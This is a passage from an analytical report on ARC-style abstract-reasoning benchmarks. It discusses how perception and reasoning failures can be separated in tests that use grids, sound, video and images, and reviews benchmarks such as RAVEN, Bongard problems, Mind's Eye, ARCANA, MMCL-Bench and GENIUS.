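They also point out that language has come back into ARC "through the back door", because many of the best solvers write Python programs and were trained on enormous amounts of code. This is a good criticism of the idea that ARC isolates core knowledge, but it weakens their complaint about fairness. A model that receives the grid as numbers and reasons about it in words or code isn't taking a purely visual test. Like a blind person with a tactile copy of the puzzle, it may be at a disadvantage but isn't shut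 out. The objection about scope is stronger, since success on grids alone doesn't show that a system is good at every kind of abstraction.

### Was perception the limit in ARC-AGI-3?

ARC Prize wanted its games to be hard because of the reasoning they require, so nothing moves until the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that perception wasn't holding models back when the benchmark came out. It cites one game that Claude Opus 4.6 failed without the Duke harness but played almost perfectly with it, and concludes that the model must have been able to get the information it needed from the screens.

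That doesn't quite follow, because a model using this harness can run code, and a short program can find every connected shape on a screen or list which cells have changed. So the harness may have done some of the seeing for the model, as well as helping it remember and plan.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* takes the opposite view, that perception "governs" success in these games. Its main demonstration uses the first level of ls20, which people finish in about ten actions. Given the screen as raw numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions and failed. Given an image, it needed 12 to 24, and when it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it needed six. The difference is large, but it comes from a single trial on one easy level.

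The paper's larger test gives much weaker support. Its agent scored 59.4% on the public games without the special map and description of each screen, and 63.5% with them, in one run each. The paper attributes 72% of the points lost in the first run to "perceptual misinduction", which it defines as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. By that definition, an agent that sees a lever clearly but thinks it opens a door, when it actually reverses gravity, would count as misperceiving, though most people would call that a mistake about the rules.

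Another of its results helps separate reasoning from seeing. The perception program reconstructed every grid cell correctly on 23 games that the developer had not used to build it, but it guessed correctly which object the player controls in only 6 of the 14 games with keyboard controls. Even a player that sees the screen perfectly still has to learn what things do by trying them.

OpenAI and ARC Prize measured large gains when models could keep their earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning doesn't help a model see the screen more clearly, so the gains show that memory was a serious limit too.

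### What the scores of late 2026 settle

For grids, the dispute is nearly settled in practice. By November 2026, the best model had nearly perfect scores on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 and, with its memory features on, ARC-AGI-3. A model can't score that high if it often misreads the grids or misses the rules. Any disadvantage language models have on a test without words no longer keeps the best of them from scoring well.

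The scores don't show whether reasoning or seeing was the bigger obstacle, because newer models have improved at both. They also don't show that these models see grids as people do. A model could trace the frame in the first example by calculating positions in the string, without forming anything like an image.

Scores from numbers also can't be assumed to apply to pictures. The models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2025 did far worse with images than with text, and a high score from numbers doesn't show that this weakness has gone. It does make the weakness easier to identify. If a model reliably solves a task from numbers but fails the same task as a picture, it can clearly work out the rule, so it must be misreading the picture or losing track of exactly where each cell belongs.

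## What must a test in another modality preserve?

A test that uses photographs, sounds or video can drop ARC's grids, but it must keep the features that make an ARC score informative. The seven conditions below are inferred from the reasons for ARC's design and are not an established standard.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The content needs no learned knowledge | People and systems that know more about the subject score higher |
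| Each task has a new rule | A developer can program the rules in advance or train for them |
| There are few demonstrations | A solver can learn from practice on the task instead of working out the rule |
| Each task has one checkable answer | Lucky guesses, or a judge's opinion, affect the score |
| Ordinary people have solved every task | A low AI score may only mean that the task is faulty |
| The hidden tasks are unlike the public ones | Practice on imitations of the public tasks prepares a system for the hidden ones |
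| The difficulty lies in the rule | A low score may only mean that the solver saw or heard badly |

Changing the details of a task doesn't necessarily give it a new rule. *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for audio models with 300 short episodes of each type of task. In one type, drum sounds stand for plus, minus and times, and the meanings change with every episode, so nobody can learn them beforehand. In another, the answer is always the number of drum hits. By ARC's standard, those 300 episodes are 300 inputs for a single rule, so a developer who has seen one can prepare for all of them.

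A checkable answer is also harder to get from a recording than from a grid. The designer of a grid task decides what the output is, but someone may have to measure what a recording contains. In *AuDiR*, Wei, Ma and Chen (2026) ask which of two vessels is taller, judging by the sound of water pouring into them. They first worked out the correct answers from the pitch of the same recordings, but this put one pair in the wrong order because the pitch estimate wasn't precise enough to separate heights only a centimetre apart. They now take the answers from ruler measurements. They also rejected a task that had models identify a gun from its shot, because a solver either recognises the gun or doesn't, and has no rule to apply.

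### One rule in three modalities

The rule from the first chapter, "keep only the element that occurs once", shows what changes when a task moves from a grid to another modality. The sound and motion versions below are invented examples.

In the grid version, each element is a coloured block that people see at a glance, the main rival rule is "keep the leftmost", and a program checks every cell of the answer.

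In the sound version, an element is a tone. The solver hears three tones with a pause after each, and the output has silence in place of the tones that the rule removes. A direct translation of the grid task might use these pitches, where more hertz means a higher tone:

| Sequence | Tones, in hertz | "Occurs once" keeps | "Lowest" keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 300, 500, 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Pair 2 | 600, 400, 600 | 400 | 400 |
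| Test input | 350, 350, 550 | 550 | both 350s |

"Keep the lowest tone" now fits both pairs. The grid version doesn't have this problem because people don't rank colours from low to high as they do tones. The designer needs a third pair, such as 450, 700, 450, in which the odd tone is the highest. Chollet warns that a designer's unstated assumptions may favour either people or machines, and the order of pitches would be easy to overlook.

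Most people can hear without training which of these tones match, but only if the tones come slowly enough. When two tones alternate quickly, listeners may hear two streams, one high and one low, instead of a single sequence. This becomes more likely as the gap in pitch widens (Calcus, 2024, *Development of auditory scene analysis*). A listener who hears two streams could reasonably treat each stream as an element. Unlike a grid, which stays on the page, a sound is gone as soon as it ends, so solvers should be able to replay the tones as often as they like. Otherwise the test would partly measure memory.

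When the elements are short melodies, two can match without having a tone in common. A rise from 300 to 400 hertz, for example, is the same melody as a rise from 600 to 800 hertz, at a different pitch. *The MUSE Benchmark* (2025) cites evidence that people recognise a melody when its pitch is shifted like this, whatever their musical expertise. If the third element is a fall from 400 to 300 hertz, most listeners would probably choose it as the odd one out. A program that compares exact pitches would find that no two of the three elements match.

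Solvers could answer by filling eight time slots, each with one of ten tones or silence. This allows about 214 million answers, so a blind guess would almost never be right, and a program can check the result exactly. Singing the answer wouldn't work, because people can't reliably sing at exactly 550 hertz. An on-off switch for each of the three tones would be simpler, but a blind guess would be right one time in eight, and the switches would reveal that the rule removes tones.

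In the motion version, three identical grey discs move against a plain background. Two bounce up and down and the third travels in a circle. The elements are discs, but the feature that has to occur only once is the way a disc moves. Many more rival rules are possible in this version, because each disc also has a speed, a starting point and a distance travelled. If the circling disc is always the fastest, "keep the fastest" also fits every demonstration, so the designer has to vary all these features independently.

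People see without training that one disc moves differently. But if the other two bounce in unison, viewers might take them for the ends of a single object, as the infants did in the rod experiment, in this case an invisible bar. They would then see two elements, each occurring once. Starting the discs at different times should prevent this.

The solver could answer by clicking on the disc to keep, but a random guess would be right one time in three. A stricter format would have the solver mark the disc's position on a coarse grid at eight moments. A program could check those marks exactly, but the answer would be much like a stack of ARC grids.

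### Do hearing and motion have core knowledge?

Motion arguably counts as core knowledge, because Spelke's core system for objects covers movement and contact, which a still grid can't show directly. A video test might therefore fit her theory better than ARC does, although this is an inference from the theory.

People can track only a limited number of objects at once. *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision* (Coubart, Streri and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that lets infants track up to three objects in parallel. Adults may manage more, but a clip with a dozen moving discs would probably test how well people track objects as much as whether they find the rule.

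Hearing has its own way of picking out objects. In *Evidence for temporal-coherence-based segregation of complex auditory scenes* by Polver, Kovács and colleagues (2026), 33 sleeping newborns heard clouds of 20 tones that changed pitch at random every twentieth of a second. In some clouds, 5, 10 or all 20 of the tones held their pitches for 0.8 seconds. The newborns' brain activity suggests that they separated the steady tones from the rest. Polver and colleagues relate this to common fate, the principle that parts that change together belong together, which would also explain the rod experiment.

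The ability to separate sounds is incomplete at birth. In another experiment that Calcus reviews, six-month-olds noticed when one component of a complex tone was out of tune by 4%, while adults noticed when it was out by 1% to 2%. Children keep improving until adolescence. A test for adults can rely on the mature ability, but its designers shouldn't call all of it innate.

Number and duration seem to apply to hearing as well as sight. *Crossing the Boundary*, a paper on how infants represent spoken sequences, reports that six-month-olds can tell 8 sounds from 16. They can tell visible quantities apart at the same two-to-one ratio. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* reports that newborns can match what they hear to what they see at a ratio of three to one. Infants in their first year can also distinguish the durations of both sounds and visual events, according to *Newborns' Asymmetrical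 Processing of Order From Sequentially Presented Magnitudes*.

It is much less certain that infants can find rules in sounds. In a 1999 experiment, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds patterns of syllables such as "ga ti ga". The infants then reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether they followed the same pattern. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) combined 20 reports on such patterns, covering 1,318 infants. It concluded that infants learn the patterns best from material that is meaningful to them, such as speech or pictures of animals, and less well from bare tones or shapes.

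Even the basic finding is now in doubt. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated the syllable experiment with new materials in 30 laboratories. Among the 650 infants they analysed, aged 5 to 12 months, they found no sign of learning the rule. Their statistical comparison favoured no effect by about 30 to 1. Only 19 of the infants closely matched the original group in age, language and test method, but if the ability were as robust as textbooks suggest, it should have appeared in the larger sample.

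This result doesn't rule out an ARC-style test in sound. The basic concepts only have to supply the elements and simple relations between them, while the test measures the ability to find the rule. A reasonable list for sound, again an inference, would include separate sources, common fate, approximate number and duration. It could also include recognising a melody at a new pitch, which people learn to do without formal training. Some of ARC's concepts, such as containment, have no obvious equivalent in a sequence of tones.

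### Natural or artificial material

Photographs and recordings bring learned knowledge back into the test. Suppose a photograph shows two Braeburn apples and a Gala, and the rule is to keep the fruit that occurs once. Someone who grows apples would see the answer immediately, but someone who can't tell the varieties apart wouldn't. *RAIL* (2026), a test of audio models based on a theory of human abilities, has similar problems in its section on fluid reasoning. In one example, the solver has to give the rule by which several speech clips count as expressing surprise. In another, the solver has to count how many times a piece of music modulates, or changes key, which people can't do unless they know what modulation is.

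If an audio test uses artificial material such as tones, a solver who hears 300, 500 and 500 Hz can write them down as 0 1 1 and treat the rest of the task as a grid puzzle with one row. The test then measures transcription plus a skill that ARC already measures. Artificial tones are also easy to generate, so developers would have an unlimited supply of practice material.

One compromise is to use recorded sounds whose identity doesn't matter. In one of the tasks by Chen and colleagues, the model is given two drum sounds labelled A and B, then a clip of three hits, and has to give the order of the hits, such as ABA. It has to tell the sounds apart, but identifying the drums doesn't help. Dog barks and doorbells would be riskier, because a model that can name them could turn the clip into words.

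Designers could also base rules on relations that people perceive easily in one modality but that are hard to recognize in a written list. For example, people can hear that a melody has been moved to a new pitch, or see that a disc starts moving because another disc hits it. A list of pitches or positions would contain the necessary information, just as a string of digits contains the closed frame in the previous chapter, but the solver would have to calculate the relation. This proposal is untested, and a model with good transcription software could still do the calculation.

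### Separating perception from reasoning

A matched symbolic version presents the same task as text, so the solver doesn't have to see or hear anything. Wei and colleagues use a version of this control that gives a model more help at each stage. For a recording of a passing car, the model first receives only the sound and a question about the car's speed. It then also receives the rule that relates pitch to speed, and finally the two pitches it needs, written as text. Over 201 questions, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 29.3%, 31.3% and 98.5% at the three stages. With the rule but no sound, it scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing among four options.

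The model could evidently apply the rules but got little of what it needed from the recordings. However, the text contained only the relevant pitches, so the model didn't have to work out what in the recordings mattered. In an ARC-style test, working that out is part of finding the rule, so the text version should list the pitch, loudness, length and timing of every tone without stating the rule.

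Wei and colleagues classify each question by the first stage at which the model gets it right, but caution that this doesn't prove why the model failed earlier. Lucky guesses are one reason for caution. A model that guessed every time would get about 14% of the questions right for the first time at the third stage, and those would count as failures of perception even though the model had not used the recordings. Open answers, like the time slots above, would largely remove this problem.

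A perception-only pretest checks whether the solver can make the distinctions a task requires. Chen and colleagues' hardest task was to decode words in Morse code, and all five models scored zero. The researchers then gave three of the models the signals for all 26 letters and had them identify a single letter. The best model was right 11.5% of the time, against 3.8% for guessing, so we can infer almost nothing about its reasoning from its failure on whole words. A simpler pretest, such as judging whether a single beep was long or short, would have been even better, because comparing one signal with 26 others also takes memory.

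A model can fail a pretest even when it receives usable sound. *SonicBench* (2026) reports that the part of an audio model that first processes sound captures pitch and loudness, but that later parts lose or misinterpret them. The pretest shows only whether the model as a whole can use this information.

Scoring stated rules shows when a solver reached the right answer for the wrong reason. In the tone task, a solver who ignores the demonstrations and says "keep the last tone" still gets the test input right. With invented tones, a program could catch this by applying each stated rule to new sequences, replacing the human graders that Beger and colleagues needed.

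### How one score can hide different errors

In a hypothetical example, two models each solve 60 of 100 tone tasks. For every task, each model also writes down the tones it hears in the demonstrations and test input, and separately solves a text version.

| On the 40 failed tasks, the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard the tones but solved the text version | 22 | 5 |
| Heard the tones correctly but failed the text version | 8 | 27 |
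| Misheard the tones and failed the text version | 6 | 6 |
| Heard the tones correctly and solved the text version | 4 | 2 |

Both models score 60%, but perfect hearing would raise Model A to about 82% and Model B only to about 65%. The last row contains tasks where a model could do each part separately but failed to combine them, perhaps because it lost track of a tone before answering.

Wang and colleagues counted only the first mistake on each task. Counting this way would classify 28 of Model A's 40 failures as perception errors, including the six in the third row that the model would still fail with perfect hearing.

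The rules given with the 60 correct answers also need checking. If five of Model A's correct answers came with rules that fail on new sequences, Model A found a sound rule and gave the right answer in only 55 tasks.

The leading models of late 2026 solve nearly every ARC-AGI-2 task when it is given as numbers, so most of their failures on a simple sound test would probably belong in the first row. These models would struggle mainly to hear the tones, whereas people would hear them easily and have to think about the rule.

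## How well has the design worked with images?

Researchers have built many tests that require models to reason about pictures, but each keeps only some of ARC's features. Several reuse a few rules across thousands of puzzles, and most publish every item. When a model scores low, it is often unclear whether it missed the rule or misread the pictures.

### Puzzles that gave away their answers

The earliest large tests copied Raven's matrices. In 2018 DeepMind released Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), more than a million computer-made puzzles in the same format, each with eight answer options. All the puzzles drew on the same short list of relations, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes. DeepMind's main network got about 63% right on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on. It got about 17% when the shapes' sizes and shades were outside the range it had trained on, compared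 with 12.5% for guessing.

RAVEN, a similar set of 70,000 puzzles, followed in 2019. Its designers made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer, to tempt careless solvers. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the other seven options might be two triangles of the wrong shade, two of the wrong size, and three large black shapes that aren't triangles. Five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are black. A solver who combines the most common shape, size and shade gets the right answer without looking at the puzzle.

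Neural networks learned this shortcut. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network could get more than 90% right from the eight options alone, without the matrix. They then rebuilt the options so that, for instance, four were triangles and four squares, four large and four small, four black and four grey. The same network's accuracy then fell to about chance.

ARC has no answer options to compare, so this shortcut can't arise there. For tests that do offer options, one easy check is to remove the question and see whether a model still gets the answers right.

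### Bongard problems, from drawings to photographs

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a different kind of puzzle in 1967. The solver sees six drawings on the left and six on the right, and has to state the rule that separates the two groups. In one of the simplest, all the shapes on the left are triangles and those on the right have four sides. Bongard wrote a hundred of these puzzles by hand, and their rules vary about as much as ARC's.

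The answer to a Bongard problem is a sentence, so someone has to judge whether it is right. In later versions, such as Bongard-LOGO, which uses line drawings, the solver instead assigns a new picture to one of the two groups. A program can check that answer, but random guessing is right half the time.

Two later tests replaced the drawings with photographs. In Bongard-HOI (2022), one group of photographs shows people doing a particular thing with an object, such as riding a bicycle, and the other shows people doing something else with the same kind of object, so recognizing the object is not enough to tell the groups apart. Bongard-OpenWorld (2024) uses a much wider range of concepts. People scored about 91% on each test, while the best models scored 62% on Bongard-HOI and 64% on Bongard-OpenWorld. Both model scores are too old to show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

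Photographs require learned knowledge, and they also make unintended rules much harder to exclude. A drawing of a triangle has a handful of features, but a photograph of a cyclist also includes weather, clothing, a background and a camera angle. If all six riders happen to be outdoors and two of the other photographs were taken indoors, a solver could mistake "outdoors" for the intended rule. A designer would have to check hundreds of such features.

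### Mind's Eye and the limits of a very low score

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) went back to computer-made drawings. It has eight types of multiple-choice task, with 100 items each. In one type, modelled on Bongard problems, the solver sees six figures and picks the one that lacks a property the other five share, such as being closed and convex.

Most of the other tasks have no hidden rule. In the paper-folding task, for example, a square sheet is shown being folded twice and then punched. Suppose the sheet is eight units wide, the right half goes over the left and the top half over the bottom, and the punch goes through one unit from the left edge and two from the bottom. The unfolded sheet has four holes:

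| Hole | Distance from left edge | Distance from bottom edge |
|---|---|---|
| Where the punch went in | 1 | 2 |
| Mirrored left to right | 7 | 2 |
| Mirrored bottom to top | 1 | 6 |
| Mirrored both ways | 7 | 6 |

The solver picks this pattern from four options. The wrong options have a hole missing, mirrored or in a random place. People usually find this demanding, but they know from the start what folding does. The task therefore measures how well they can picture a known operation, while ARC mainly measures whether they can work out an unknown one.

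Averaged over the eight tasks, people scored 81%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33%. Guessing would give 23%. On the Bongard-style task alone, the figures were 68%, 29% and about 16%.

The models did about equally badly on easy, medium and hard items, whereas people did much worse on hard ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models lack the basic mental operations altogether, but scores this close to guessing will vary little with difficulty whatever the cause. A model that could mentally fold paper but misread every drawing would show the same pattern.

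Three other findings help a little to explain the models' errors. Raising the image resolution made no significant difference to a small Qwen model's performance, so blurry images weren't its problem, although a model can also misread a sharp image. On paper folding, people's mistakes tended to fall on the option most like the right one, while the models' mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, much as they would be if the models were guessing. In a block-rotation task, the small Qwen model's reasoning often described the right rotation, but the model then chose the wrong option or got the angles wrong. The study has no text version of the same items, which would show how the models perform when they don't have to interpret images.

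The human data are also incomplete. Thirty people each answered 40 questions from a pool of 160, so nobody tried the other 640 items. On the hard items, people's accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance level on most of the tasks. ARC Prize would have dropped any task that fewer than two people could solve.

Learned knowledge can also mislead a model. Some models mistook the symmetrical line drawings for chains of molecules, and one treated the folding task as origami. Similarly, GPT-5.5 mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for Tetris.

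### ARC-like grids shown as pictures

EasyARC, the simplified ARC-style test from the first chapter, dates from June 2025. Unsal and Akkus built it after even the best vision-language models they tested scored close to 0% on the original ARC tasks when given only images. They wrote programs that generate five types of task at three levels of difficulty, on grids between three and ten cells wide.

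In the counting task, a grid might have a green background with a few scattered red cells and one connected clump of four. The correct output is a row of four red cells, because the rule is to count the cells in the largest clump of the rarer colour. At the easy level there are no clumps, and the solver counts all the cells of the rarer colour.

Of the five models tested, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 20%. It did fairly well at spotting which colour was missing and badly at counting. Unsal and Akkus suggest that it had a "blurry" impression of the images that captured the general layout but not the details. One of its correct answers supports this. The model wrote that a grid with one yellow cell gave an output of two cells, and that a grid with one teal cell gave an output of one. Counting can't give both results, so the model had evidently misread the first pair, but it still settled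 on the right rule.

In other cases the model gave the right rule but then drew only half of a diagonal line. Misreading the image can't entirely explain this error, because the prompt seems to have supplied the test grid as text and only the demonstrations as an image.

QVQ-72B, the one reasoning model in the study, copied the images into text and then worked from that. Unsal and Akkus regard this as a failure to reason visually, but it is a sensible way to solve a grid puzzle, because a grid, like the tones in the previous chapter, can be written down without losing information.

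In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) kept the grids but changed the rules so that each of their 200 tasks represents something from the real world, such as candles burning down on a cake, rings settling on a tapered column or a cat with its ears and tail. They call this far analogy, because the solver has to connect coloured squares with something that hardly resembles them.

In one melting task, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the two become cold water of the same total volume. If a block of five ice cells sits in nine cells of hot water, the output has 14 blue cells with a level surface. Three other melting tasks have different conditions, such as sunlight reaching the ice.

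The real-world story helps people, but solvers can work out the rule from the grid alone. A solver who has never seen ice could notice that teal cells change only next to red ones and that the number of cells stays the same. Across all the tasks, people who named a suitable analogy were more likely to get the grid right, with a moderate correlation of 0.39.

Some tasks are too hard for most people. One represents Kepler's second law, under which the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and only one of the six people who tried it succeeded. Chen, Wang and Wang admit that readers may find it far-fetched. The test's 200 tasks still include 13 that fewer than two people solved under exact scoring.

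The 80 human participants were undergraduates, who had one attempt at each task. The models had twelve, split between two kinds of input and two prompts, and got credit if any of the twelve was right:

| Solver | Attempts | Exactly right | Also counting minor slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 18.7% | 24.9% |
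| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

A minor slip is an answer that follows the right rule but has one or two wrong cells. One researcher judged all the slips by hand, so the exact column is more reliable. Gemini's score rises 14 points when slips count as correct, which suggests that it often found the right rule but got one or two cells wrong.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2025, so its score of 7.2% here, with twelve attempts, seems oddly low. Chen, Wang and Wang left each model at its default reasoning setting, which for some models may have meant very little reasoning. All four models are also about a year old, and ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen a lot since their release, so ARCANA may be much easier for current models.

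On ARCANA, GPT-5.2 got 38.3% of tasks exactly right from numbers and 37.3% with pictures. A year earlier, o3 had scored about 70 points lower on ConceptARC from images than from text. Newer models may read grids much better, but ARCANA's picture prompts also told the model to look for analogies. If those prompts included the numbers, the model didn't need to rely on the picture. GPT-5.2's pooled score is ten points higher than its score in either condition, so each form of input helped with some tasks that the other did not.

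### Rules taught through images and video

Grids don't show how well the design works with ordinary pictures. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 102 tasks that use photographs, diagrams, screenshots, illustrated manuals and video. In each task, the model receives teaching material and then has to apply it to a new case.

The tasks fall into three groups. Tasks in the first group provide a set of rules, such as those of a board game with altered moves. Tasks in the second provide a procedure, such as the steps for assembling furniture. Only the third group resembles ARC, because the model has to discover an unstated rule. In one type of task, it gets labeled reference pictures of leaves, works out which features decide the label, and classifies new leaves. In another, it observes a simulated irrigation system over time and infers what drives the changes. The percentages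 reported for each group imply that there are about 21 of these discovery tasks.

The designers tried to keep familiar knowledge out by altering the rules of existing games and procedures, and by revising or dropping tasks that a solver could do without the teaching material. When they withheld the material on a subset of tasks, GPT-5.4 solved none of them. The same kind of check revealed the flaw in RAVEN.

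Scoring is nearly as strict as ARC's. Each task has a checklist, and the answer has to meet every item on it. A language model does the checking, and three different models used as checkers agreed on more than 90% of the items. GPT-5.4, in its reasoning mode, had the best result in May 2026:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Checklist items met | 76.6% |
| Whole tasks solved | 26.5% |
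| Stated rules | 32.7% |
| Procedures | 18.8% |
| Discovered rules | 23.8% (about 5 of 21 tasks) |

The gap between 76.6% and 26.5% means a typical failure was mostly right, with one wrong coordinate or one skipped step. It isn't clear whether people would do better, because the main results cover only models. Some tasks involve long manuals and dense diagrams, and a person working without notes could easily miss a detail too.

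Chen, Yin and colleagues also did what Sinha and colleagues did not, and rewrote some of their tasks as text. They could do this only for tasks that lose nothing in translation, most of them computer-generated. On these, GPT-5.4's success rate rose in steps:

| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original images | 37.5% |
| Images, plus a text description of the new case | 62.5% |
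| Images, plus text versions of the new case and the teaching material | 75% |
| Text only | 75% |

The subset may have had as few as eight tasks, since every percentage is a multiple of 12.5%. If so, a single task changes the score by 12.5 points, but the rise from 37.5% to 75% is still large enough to suggest that misread pictures caused many of the failures.

However, better visual perception alone might not produce the whole gain, because the researchers reduced the material to a clear statement of the relevant evidence. As with the text versions in earlier chapters, this left the model less to work out about what mattered.

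### Easy questions with no rule to find

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models read pictures, which matters if misreading them causes so many failures. It also tested simple skills such as arithmetic and following instructions. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

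The 544 questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions include an image, 228 are text only, and Google DeepMind keeps 432 private.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each of the five could get every family right at least some of the time, so their mistakes were mostly lapses.

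Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text, presumably because a model that has miscounted objects can't correct the count by reasoning for longer.

The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the resulting error rates don't apply to pictures in general.

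Humanity's First Exam is not an ARC-style test, since its questions include exact instructions. Its list of skills includes analogical reasoning, the one closest to ARC, but the final version has no questions of that type. It is more useful as a guide to the problems an ARC-style picture test would face. A task with three demonstration pairs and one test input has seven pictures. A model that reads each picture correctly 97% of the time will read all seven correctly only 81% of the time, and at 90% per picture the figure falls to 48%. These are rough estimates, because a solver can often find the rule despite misreading one demonstration, but they show how a model that reads individual pictures well could still lose many points on a test meant to measure reasoning.

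*HumanSightBench* (2026) could serve a similar purpose. It has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, from reading text to tracking objects. Its designers checked that people could answer the questions, without relying on model results to do so, and removed those that a model could answer from text or general knowledge. They report consistent weaknesses in the models tested. Either test could be used as a pretest for an ARC-style one if it covers the distinctions that the later tasks depend on.

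### How the tests compare

Measured against five of the conditions in the previous chapter, the tests have different gaps:

| Test | New rule in each task | Learned knowledge | Hidden items | Human data | Perception separated from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | No, a short list of rules | Very little | No | 84% | No |
| Bongard tests with photographs | Often | A lot | No | 91% | No |
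| EasyARC | No, five types of task | Very little | No | None | No |
| Mind's Eye | No, eight types of task | Very little | No | 81%, on a fifth of the items | Only image resolution tested |
| MMCL-Bench | Mostly | Some | Unclear | None in the main results | Yes, on a small subset |
| ARCANA | Yes | Often helpful | No | 58%, exact answers | Partly, with text and picture versions |
| Humanity's First Exam | No rule to find | Very little | Yes, 79% of them | Reviewers judged the questions easy | Image questions mostly test perception |

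The tests that require the least learned knowledge tend to have the fewest rules, because a program generates their puzzles. That makes these tests easy to practise for. Sinha and colleagues supply 20,000 extra training items made from the same templates as their test.

In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to state the rule behind a set of examples before answering. In one of their test tasks, each picture shows two numbers with a question mark between them. If "2 ? 7" goes with 14 and "3 ? 5" with 15, the question mark stands for multiplication, and the model has to apply it to a new pair. The model's score on this task rose from 74.8% to 93.1%.

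Li and colleagues credit the habit of stating the rule. That may well have helped, but their training data also included pictures of arithmetic with rules of this kind, and the 74.8% is the model's score before that training. There are only a few arithmetic operations, so a model that has practised them all has little left to discover. The same could happen with EasyARC's five types of task.

ARCANA and MMCL-Bench do better on this point because people helped devise or select each task. The tradeoff is that both are small, with 200 tasks in ARCANA and 102 in MMCL-Bench, and some tasks assume a lot of knowledge. ARCANA's tasks are also all online, so any future model may have trained on them. Creating a hundred new tasks, keeping them private, and giving each to people and models both as numbers and as a picture would fix ARCANA's two largest gaps with modest effort. MMCL-Bench would be harder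 to fix because most of its photographs and videos have no exact equivalent in text.

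## How well has it worked with generated images, video and sound?

Most of the picture tests in the previous chapter let the solver pick an answer or write a short one. Some newer tests require a model to draw its answer or show it in a video. This is closer to ARC, where the solver constructs the output grid. Image and video generators from 2025 and early 2026 did badly on these tests, but their scores don't separate missed rules from inexact drawing and grading mistakes. Tests of sound are further from ARC, because most of their questions offer a fixed set of answers and use rules that the solver is told or already knows.

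### Drawing by a new rule

*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators can follow rules they haven't seen before. It has 510 hand-written tasks, divided into three groups.

The first group has 86 tasks, in which the model has to infer a user's unstated visual preference. It sees pictures in several styles and the user's opinions of them, then has to draw something new in the style the user prefers.

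The second group, with 213 tasks, gives new meanings to symbols or images. A plain blue square might mean "remove this object", and a function called f might mean "make it melt". The designers chose symbols that had no such meaning before.

The 211 tasks in the third group test whether the model can set aside what it already knows. Some invent a rule that contradicts common sense, for example that red things are heavy and blue things are light. Under that rule, a red feather should outweigh a blue anvil. Other tasks use a phrase with two meanings, such as "green hand", which can be a novice or a hand with green skin, and the model has to decide from the context which one to draw.

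Only the first group, about a sixth of the test, resembles ARC, because most of the other tasks state their rules. The "green hand" tasks also depend on learned knowledge, since a model that doesn't know the idiom can't choose the right meaning.

These are the marks for following the rule, out of 100, for three of the twelve models tested:

| Type of task | Nano Banana Pro | SeeDream 4.5 | Bagel |
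|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated preference | 66.9 | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| New meaning for a symbol | 71.4 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| New meaning for an image | 76.7 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Rule against common sense | 53.0 | 40.1 | 22.3 |
| Phrase with two meanings | 35.5 | 35.0 | 33.5 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score, 57.2. It did much worse with rules that contradict common sense than with new symbols. An and colleagues conclude that models fall back on what they learned in training, which seems plausible. Inferring a preference, the most ARC-like task, was not especially hard for the two better models.

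### How one model grades another's pictures

A program can check an ARC grid cell by cell, but it can't easily tell whether a drawing shows a melting chair. An and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro grade the pictures. It scored each picture 0, 1 or 2 on following the rule, on preserving what should stay the same, and on looking good. To make the grading less subjective, people had written a description of what a correct picture must contain for each task.

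In the overall score, the rule counts for 60%, consistency for 35% and appearance for 5%. A picture that ignores the rule can score 40 out of 100 if it preserves the right objects and looks good. Under ARC's scoring, such an answer would get zero, so a score of 57.2 is not the share of tasks solved. The grader gives an exact copy of the original picture zero for consistency, but a slightly altered copy might get past this check.

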